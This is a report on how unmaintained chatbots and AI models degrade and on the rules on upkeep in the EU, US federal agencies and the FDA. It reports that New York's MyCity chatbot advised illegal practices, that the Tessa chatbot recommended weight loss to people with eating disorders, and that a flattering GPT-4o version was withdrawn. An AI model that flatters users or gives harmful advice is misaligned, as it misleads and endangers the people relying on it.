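There are good reasons to expect a neglected product to get worse, but measuring how much worse requires something to compare it with. The ideal test would take one product in use at many sites, keep maintaining it at a random half of them and leave it alone at the others. Researchers would grade a sample of answers from every site at the start and again a year later. Then

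effect of upkeep = change in accuracy at maintained sites − change in accuracy at neglected sites

Suppose 32 cities run the invented housing-benefit assistant, all starting at 92% accuracy, and only half of them maintain it. If accuracy after a year averages 89% in the maintained half and 77% in the neglected half, maintenance made a difference of 12 percentage points. That figure already accounts for any harm from bad updates, which would have lowered the maintained cities' scores.

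The number of sites matters more than the number of questions, because one new rule can spoil many answers in the same city. If the yearly change in accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between cities, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 10² ≈ 16 cities in each group

Few cities would agree to an experiment that misleads tenants. A safer version would send the same questions to the live assistant and a frozen copy, and never show anyone the copy's answers. The evidence people usually cite about neglect comes from weaker designs and includes neither kind of test on a language-model product.

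### Chatbots that closed or stopped working

In *Why do Chatbots fail?*, Janssen, Grützner and Breitner (2021) tracked 103 real chatbots over 15 months to see how many went out of service. They then used earlier research and 20 expert interviews to identify reasons for failure and 12 factors that success depends on, and discussed the results with another group of chatbot experts.

Later research cites the study for two explanations. Some organisations launched chatbots too early, under pressure from managers and knowing little about how to build a good one. Some took chatbots offline because they didn't know how to keep evaluating and improving them. Only the second is about upkeep, and both can apply to the same chatbot.

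A count of closures can't separate the two. It can also miss neglect, since a chatbot that nobody has checked for years counts as a survivor if it is still online. The evidence linking upkeep to closure is therefore mainly the experts' opinion.

The 2021 results are also a poor guide to how long a modern product will last, because these chatbots predate today's language models. Maintaining them largely meant adding intents, whereas a modern product usually depends on a rented model.

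A more recent count comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a security study that rechecked 200 websites whose code had contained a ready-made chatbot plugin in August 2024.

| What the researchers found | Websites |
|---|---|
| In the original sample | 200 |
| Still online | 195 |
| Still contained the plugin's code | 180 |
| Showed a chatbot | 162 |
| Had a chatbot that answered | 125 |

The 37 visible chatbots that didn't answer, 23% of all visible chatbots, are the most likely cases of neglect. But some may never have worked, so the table doesn't give a rate of decay. The 15 websites that stayed online but no longer had the plugin may have removed it for good reasons. The researchers checked only whether a chatbot replied, so one with outdated answers would have passed.

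In spot checks, chatbots worked more often when the plugin's supplier managed the connection to the language model than with a type of plugin prone to set-up errors such as exhausted usage quotas. The paper suggests that many website developers lack the expertise or resources to keep a chatbot working. This hints that central upkeep helps, but owners chose their own plugins, and those who chose differently may also differ in skill or budget.

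### How predictive models age

Researchers have measured ageing much more thoroughly in predictive models than in language models. Predictive models estimate a number or a category, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's risk of infection. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on healthcare, transport, finance and weather data, and described how quality changed with time since training.

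The study's best-known result is that quality declined in 91% of cases. Each case pairs one of four types of model with one of 32 datasets, so there were at most 128 cases. Two headlines, Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, wrongly present this as a share of all machine-learning models. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, gives the correct wording in the text below its headline.

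The difference matters because the 128 possible pairs aren't a random sample of products in use. The percentage also doesn't show how large the declines were. As Towards Data Science explains, the researchers included only pairs that performed well at the start. That is sensible, because a model that never worked can't decay, but it may raise the percentage a little. Some pairs will have started well partly by luck, and their scores would tend to fall later even if nothing had changed.

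Different models also aged differently on the same dataset. An operator therefore can't work out a model's useful life from its subject alone.

Some of the clearest examples come from hospitals. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), researchers built models that imitate two companies' methods of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on patient records. Over a decade, one model's score at ranking patients by risk fell from 0.729 to 0.525, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That was the most striking decline, and only some of the models got worse. Because the models were imitations, the companies' own products may have performed differently over time.

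A change in record-keeping can be enough to make a neglected model less accurate. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, models began receiving different codes for the same illnesses, and this coincided with worse predictions.

Other hospital models lasted longer. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital declined gradually but could stay effective for more than a year after training. They also report strong evidence, from British data for 2012 to 2019, that five models of heart surgery risk declined.

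The closest comparison between updated and frozen models in their review is work by Chen and colleagues on clinical decision support software. Models trained on older patient records performed worse than models trained on more recent ones because clinical practice had changed. This is good evidence that old training data loses value. But the work didn't compare hospitals that updated a live model with hospitals that didn't, so it doesn't account for the mistakes staff can make during an update.

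A model can also become misleading while still ranking patients correctly. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for predicting sudden kidney damage. The models stayed about as good at identifying which patients were at greater risk, but the percentages they gave drifted away from the real rates. Suppose a model assigns a 4% risk to 500 patients and a 12% risk to another 500, and doctors treat everyone above 10%. If better care halves the real risks to 2% and 6%, the ranking is still right, but doctors will treat 500 people who no longer need treatment. Halving all the model's percentages would solve the problem without retraining.

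### What carries over to language models

The result about drifting percentages applies most directly to the small classifiers inside a language-model product, such as a safety filter or a tool that decides when to transfer a conversation to staff. These classifiers also calculate a score and act when it passes a threshold. The threshold can become wrong when the mix of requests changes, even if the classifier still ranks requests well.

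The speed at which sepsis models decline can't be applied to language-model products, because a sepsis model learns one task from a limited set of measurements and lacks the broad training that protects a language model on many tasks. It also can't be repaired by correcting a page of reference material.

In other ways, a neglected language-model product is more fragile. A hospital that owns its predictive model can run it indefinitely, but an operator that rents a language model has to switch to another model before the provider retires it, and most of the migrations in Kim's data came too late. Errors are also harder to find, because a city may never learn which tenants received a wrong answer, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis.

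### MyCity: wrong from the start

In October 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that used Microsoft's AI services to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash.

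The city kept the chatbot online, strengthened its warnings to users and said it would keep improving the answers. Then-mayor Eric Adams defended releasing the technology and fixing its problems while people used it. In January 2026, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down. He called it unusable and said closing it would save money while the city faced a large budget gap.

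The errors that The Markup found in New York's chatbot were most likely there from launch, and the city then failed to correct them adequately. Outdated knowledge can't explain them, because the right answers were the same at launch as they were five months later. New York had required shops to accept cash since 2020 and had banned discrimination against tenants with vouchers long before that. No test from launch day has been published, however, so we can't rule out that a change to the model made the answers worse during those five months.

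Officials did make changes, so this case is only partly one of neglect and does not show how fast an unmaintained chatbot decays. Testing the chatbot before launch on questions that a city lawyer had answered would probably have helped more than refreshing it later.

### Tessa: changed without the operator noticing

Context's *The (AI) therapist is in* reports that in 2023 the head of the US National Eating Disorders Association announced a plan to close its helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. The association withdrew Tessa within days of the helpline's closure because users had found that it recommended cutting calories and losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

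The original Tessa could hardly have done this, because researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial. NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added generative AI, which let Tessa compose new replies. The association said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

If the association's account is right, a vendor changed the product and the operator didn't notice. The fault was a regression that could occur without any change in the medical advice on eating disorders. The favourable trial had tested a different product, so its results no longer applied to the chatbot on the association's website.

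Neglect still played a part, because regular checks could have caught the problem. Every week, the association could have asked Tessa for weight-loss tips and compared the replies with the approved text. The plan to replace the helpline brought the chatbot far more attention, so the fault may have existed for some time before anyone reported it.

The charity Anxiety UK took more care with Ask Anxia, its own rule-based chatbot. Over about 18 months, staff monitored its performance and changed it in response to recurring themes. This shows that a charity can do this work. But there was no unmaintained copy to compare it with, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

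Neither MyCity nor Tessa is a clear example of decay. That may be because slow decay rarely makes the news. A chatbot that quotes last year's income limit may mislead only a few people at a time, so reporters are less likely to cover it than one that recommends breaking the law.

### Does neglect cause failure, or failure cause neglect?

Managers often cut the budget of a product that is doing badly. Neglected products could then be worse than maintained ones even if upkeep had no effect at all. Suppose that 100 assistants never change, that half of them are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate, and that managers mostly maintain the good ones:

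| | Assistants at 90% | Assistants at 60% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | 40 | 10 | 84% |
| Neglected | 10 | 40 | 66% |

Researchers who surveyed the deployments only at the end of the year would find an 18-point gap between the maintained and neglected groups, and might credit it to maintenance. Launch-day scores would show them that neither group had changed.

Closures can reverse the result. If managers shut down the 40 weak assistants they had neglected, the remaining ten would average 90%, and neglected products would seem better than maintained ones. A study of neglect therefore has to include products that closed during the year and record why they closed.

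The bias can also run the other way when operators spend most of their time on the products with the most complaints. The maintained products then tend to have more problems to begin with, just as people who often see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't.

The poor quality, low use and lack of upkeep of ExpertBot, a chatbot for finding colleagues, were all discovered at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the lack of upkeep drove users away or the organisation stopped investing in a chatbot that few people wanted.

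An operator may also close a product that hasn't failed, either to replace it with something better or because the temporary scheme it explained has ended. A rollback may be a sign of good maintenance, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that he saw a high rate of rollbacks as almost a positive, because companies were trying to get their products right.

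Better evidence could come from products that stop being maintained for reasons unrelated to their quality. If a contractor that maintains 20 cities' assistants goes bankrupt, for example, researchers could compare those assistants with similar ones maintained by other firms. This would be less reliable than a randomised trial but much more reliable than studying products that managers chose to neglect.

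### Where the 74% figure comes from

The figure in Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) comes from a survey, although the headline makes it sound like a measured rate of closure. The survey was by Sinch, a company that sells communications services to businesses and also produced the article. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), 2,527 directors and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees took part in January 2026. An independent panel company recruited them.

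Sinch asked whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down" because of a governance failure (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026).

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of exposed personal data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of invented answers or a risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because nobody could trace what had happened | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
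| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

The "yes" answers add up to 74% of organisations, not 74% of agents. Suppose 100 companies each run five agents, and 74 of the companies have rolled back one agent once. Then 74% of the companies would answer yes, although only about 15% of the agents had ever been rolled back or shut down. An agent that was offline for an afternoon would also count the same as one that was shut down permanently.

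The body of the Stacker article correctly describes the result as a share of companies. Its headline wrongly presents it as a share of chatbots, as does a heading in Sinch's *When AI chatbots fail* (2026), which says three in four deployed chatbots have already failed.

It is also unclear which organisations the 74% covers. Sinch mostly presents it as a share of organisations that had put an agent into use, but sometimes as a share of all organisations. Of those surveyed, 62% had a live agent. If the 74% applies only to them, about 46% of all organisations surveyed had rolled back or shut down an agent.

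The survey has little to do with neglect, because none of the reasons it lists is outdated information or a lack of upkeep. The question also didn't cover agents that were shut down because of cost or low use. Answers varied by role, with 77% of technical leaders reporting a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders.

Among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure rose to 81%. Sinch suggests that better monitoring lets these organisations see failures that others miss. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents, which gives them more chances of a failure, or they may have built strong safeguards because an agent had already failed. The survey questioned each respondent only once, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

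### Other failure percentages

The "67% failure rate" for chatbot projects in Netguru's *Why Most Chatbot Implementations Fail (and How to Avoid It)* is, by Netguru's own account, the share of businesses that said their chatbot technology did not meet expectations. A business can be disappointed by a chatbot and still keep it running and up to date for years.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that two in five enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps discovered only after something has gone wrong. Even if this widely reported forecast proves right, it won't show how many agents were shut down, because a demoted agent may only have to ask for approval more often.

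Researchers surveying operators about neglect would need to ask when each operator last checked its product's answers, what it changed as a result and how accurate the product was at launch. They would then have to grade a sample of current answers themselves, because an operator that has stopped checking won't know how many are wrong.

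## Who is responsible for upkeep, and what do rules require?

Neither the provider of a language model nor the operator of a product built on it can see everything that affects the product's answers. When Anthropic's software misrouted requests in August 2025, an operator could at best have noticed that some answers had got worse. When a city changes its rent cap, the provider has no reason to know that answers based on the old cap are now wrong.

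Upkeep often involves more than two parties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes between companies that train models, those that fine-tune them, those that build them into products and those that use the products. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that an operator that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's provider. If an agent looks something up on a website, the website's owner may not know that the product exists.

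### What each side has to tell the other

| Who tells whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to operator | The model's retirement date and a suggested replacement | Early enough for the operator to test the replacement |
| Provider to operator | Planned changes to the model, its filters or its serving software | Before release |
| Provider to operator | Faults that made answers worse, with dates and affected models | Once confirmed, so that the operator can recheck answers from that period |
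| Operator to provider | What the product is for and which errors would do most harm | At the start, and whenever the use changes |
| Operator to provider | Serious incidents and bad answers that the provider can reproduce | As soon as staff find them |

Outside a few regulated uses, these exchanges depend mostly on the contract. A vague contract can lead to disputes like the one over whether the vendor of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, was allowed to add generative AI to it. A clause requiring written approval for any change to how the chatbot produces replies would have left much less room for disagreement.

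### Why upkeep is short of money

Organisations often fund a chatbot as a project whose budget ends at launch. Upkeep then has to compete with new projects for money, and its benefits are hard to show because they are errors that didn't happen. Neglect also mostly harms people other than the operator, such as a tenant who overpays because the chatbot misstated the rent cap.

Public figures for the staffing of a whole product are scarce, although some companies have reported the time that single tasks take, such as the 40–90 hours Sangfor's staff needed for one filter update. For the invented housing-benefit assistant, a modest year of upkeep might look like this:

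| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grade live answers | 200 a month, 6 minutes each | 240 |
| Review pages on benefit rules | 120 pages, four times a year, 20 minutes each | 160 |
| Review the prompt | Twice a year, 24 hours each | 48 |
| Move to a newer model | Once a year, two weeks for one engineer | 80 |
| Total | | 528 |

That is about a third of one full-time job, not counting emergency repairs or model fees. Because the amount is small and the work would be shared among caseworkers, policy staff and engineers, no department may think it worth asking for the money. The city could avoid this by approving the cost of building the assistant and its first two years of upkeep together.

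### What the rules cover in December 2026

| Rule | Who has to comply | What they must monitor | Does it cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 of the EU AI Act | Organisations that release high-risk AI systems under their own name | Performance and compliance throughout the system's life | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Performance, security, and changes in the system, its data or its use | Not usually |
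| Change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers of AI medical devices that choose to have a plan | Whether each planned update passes the tests in the plan | No |

### The EU AI Act

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. The city would therefore be the provider of its assistant, and the company that trained the model would be the city's supplier. "Maker" here means a provider as the Act defines it.

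Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and security. The maker must also write a monitoring plan. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, according to the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, but the article sets no error threshold or frequency for checks. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

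Organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, tell the maker about relevant problems, report serious incidents immediately and stop using the system if it may present a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

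Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, set requirements for them and assign duties to their makers and users. These rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

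Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats it as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. That reading fits the wording on dates, but it probably has little practical effect, because monitoring under Article 72 means checking a system against requirements that don't apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems released before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly.

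The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the listed uses, which fall in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries is not among them. Using the housing-benefit assistant to explain the rent cap is probably not high-risk either, but the list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. If the city let the assistant's benefit calculator decide who qualifies, the city would probably have to comply with the high-risk rules.

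Ordinary chatbots must make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system. The Omnibus did not defer that duty, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. But a chatbot can meet this duty and still give outdated answers, such as last year's rent cap.

The Act also addresses the split in knowledge between provider and operator, but only for high-risk systems. The maker of such a system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Schnurr observes that the Act doesn't specify which information is necessary, and warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk products if the demands seem uncertain or excessive. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that companies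 including Microsoft and Apple supported or contributed to, and those companies have an interest in light demands. The concern is still reasonable, because a small operator has little power to make a large provider disclose anything.

### US federal agencies

M-25-21, or *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies to federal agencies but not to states, cities or companies. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit.

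Agencies must test high-impact systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use, so it covers both regressions and drift. The memorandum sets no monitoring interval or error limit, but an agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

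A federal chatbot that determines whether somebody can apply for public housing is very likely high-impact, while one that gives out opening hours is not. Much depends on how agencies classify the cases in between. For example, the US personnel office advised in August 2026 that some uses of AI to help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

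Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, did not reply and had not published an updated list of their AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them. These are the agencies' own reports, and a completed form doesn't show that anyone would notice if an AI system gave a wrong answer.

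### Fixed approval or free updating?

If a regulator approves one exact version of a product, the maker has a reason to leave faults unfixed, because a repair may require a new approval. But if makers can update freely, users may get a version that the original tests never covered, as happened with Tessa.

The EU's exemption for older systems can discourage firms from repairing them. Suppose a firm releases a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 and learns a year later that it marks down people who have taken career breaks. The firm stays exempt if it leaves the fault in place, although discrimination law still applies. If it makes a repair that significantly changes the design, it must comply with all the rules for high-risk systems. The firm could also lose the exemption if it rents a model that the provider retires, since it is unclear whether replacing the model counts as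 a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's legal duties. A customer that repairs a tool it bought risks taking on these duties, so it may be reluctant to fix a fault even when it is the first to see it.

M-25-21 is more flexible about updates. It requires agencies to plan for a reassessment after a "significant modification", which means a change in the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This test is sensible because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds rather than on how much code has changed.

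The FDA tries to resolve the conflict by approving future updates in advance. The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

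1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the scores it must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, the maker of software that finds lung nodules in scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners. The protocol might require the retrained version to find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans from each new scanner. If it does, the maker can release it without a new application; otherwise, the old version stays in use. Teaching the software to look for a different disease would be outside the plan.

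While the FDA was still developing this approach, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019) that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. The hospital models that got worse without any update support their case. But monitoring and plans are compatible, and a maker needs a way to release a repair once monitoring finds a fault.

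The other objection is that small losses can add up. If each update may score up to 1 percentage point below the version before it, five updates can lower a device's score from 95% to 90% while passing every test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) found in simulations that this kind of decline occurred regularly under approval policies that did not strictly control errors. Comparing each update with the original version as well as the latest one makes this less likely.

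Change control plans also suit makers that control their own models. An operator that rents a language model from a provider can't describe in advance what will change in the next version, so it can only specify the tests that any replacement must pass.

A hospital chatbot that books appointments or answers billing questions is not a medical device under US law, so the FDA's rules don't apply to it. Operators of chatbots outside those rules could still borrow the idea. The city, for instance, could let page owners publish corrections after running a few test questions, require the full test set for a new prompt, and require the head of housing to approve a new model.

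### Retiring a whole product

If an operator decides that a product is no longer worth maintaining, users need to know when it will close and where to go instead. The city should show the closing date in the assistant and tell caseworkers and any charities that link to it. If the answers are dangerous, the city has to close the assistant at once, so it makes sense to write the closing message and choose the replacement well in advance.

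The replacement needs enough capacity. In the earlier example, the assistant solved 3,600 tenants' problems a month. If half of those tenants phoned the housing office instead and each call took six minutes, caseworkers would spend 180 more hours a month on the phone, which is more than one full-time job. The eating disorders association had closed its helpline before it withdrew Tessa, so it could not simply send people back to the helpline staff.

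Some stored data must be kept and some must be deleted. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but EU data protection law prohibits keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* confirms that US federal agencies may destroy official records only under an approved schedule. An AI tool's answer can become such a record if an agency relies on it in a decision, but using the tool does not by itself create one. Use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

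A tenant may dispute a decision months after the city shuts down the assistant, so the city should keep the old prompts, the dated guidance pages and a record of which model was in use when. None of these needs to contain personal data. The city can delete the conversations on a fixed date, except those that a dispute or the law requires it to keep, and ask its suppliers to delete their copies. Staff should also cancel the access keys and remove the chat window from every page, so that tenants don't send questions that will get no reply.
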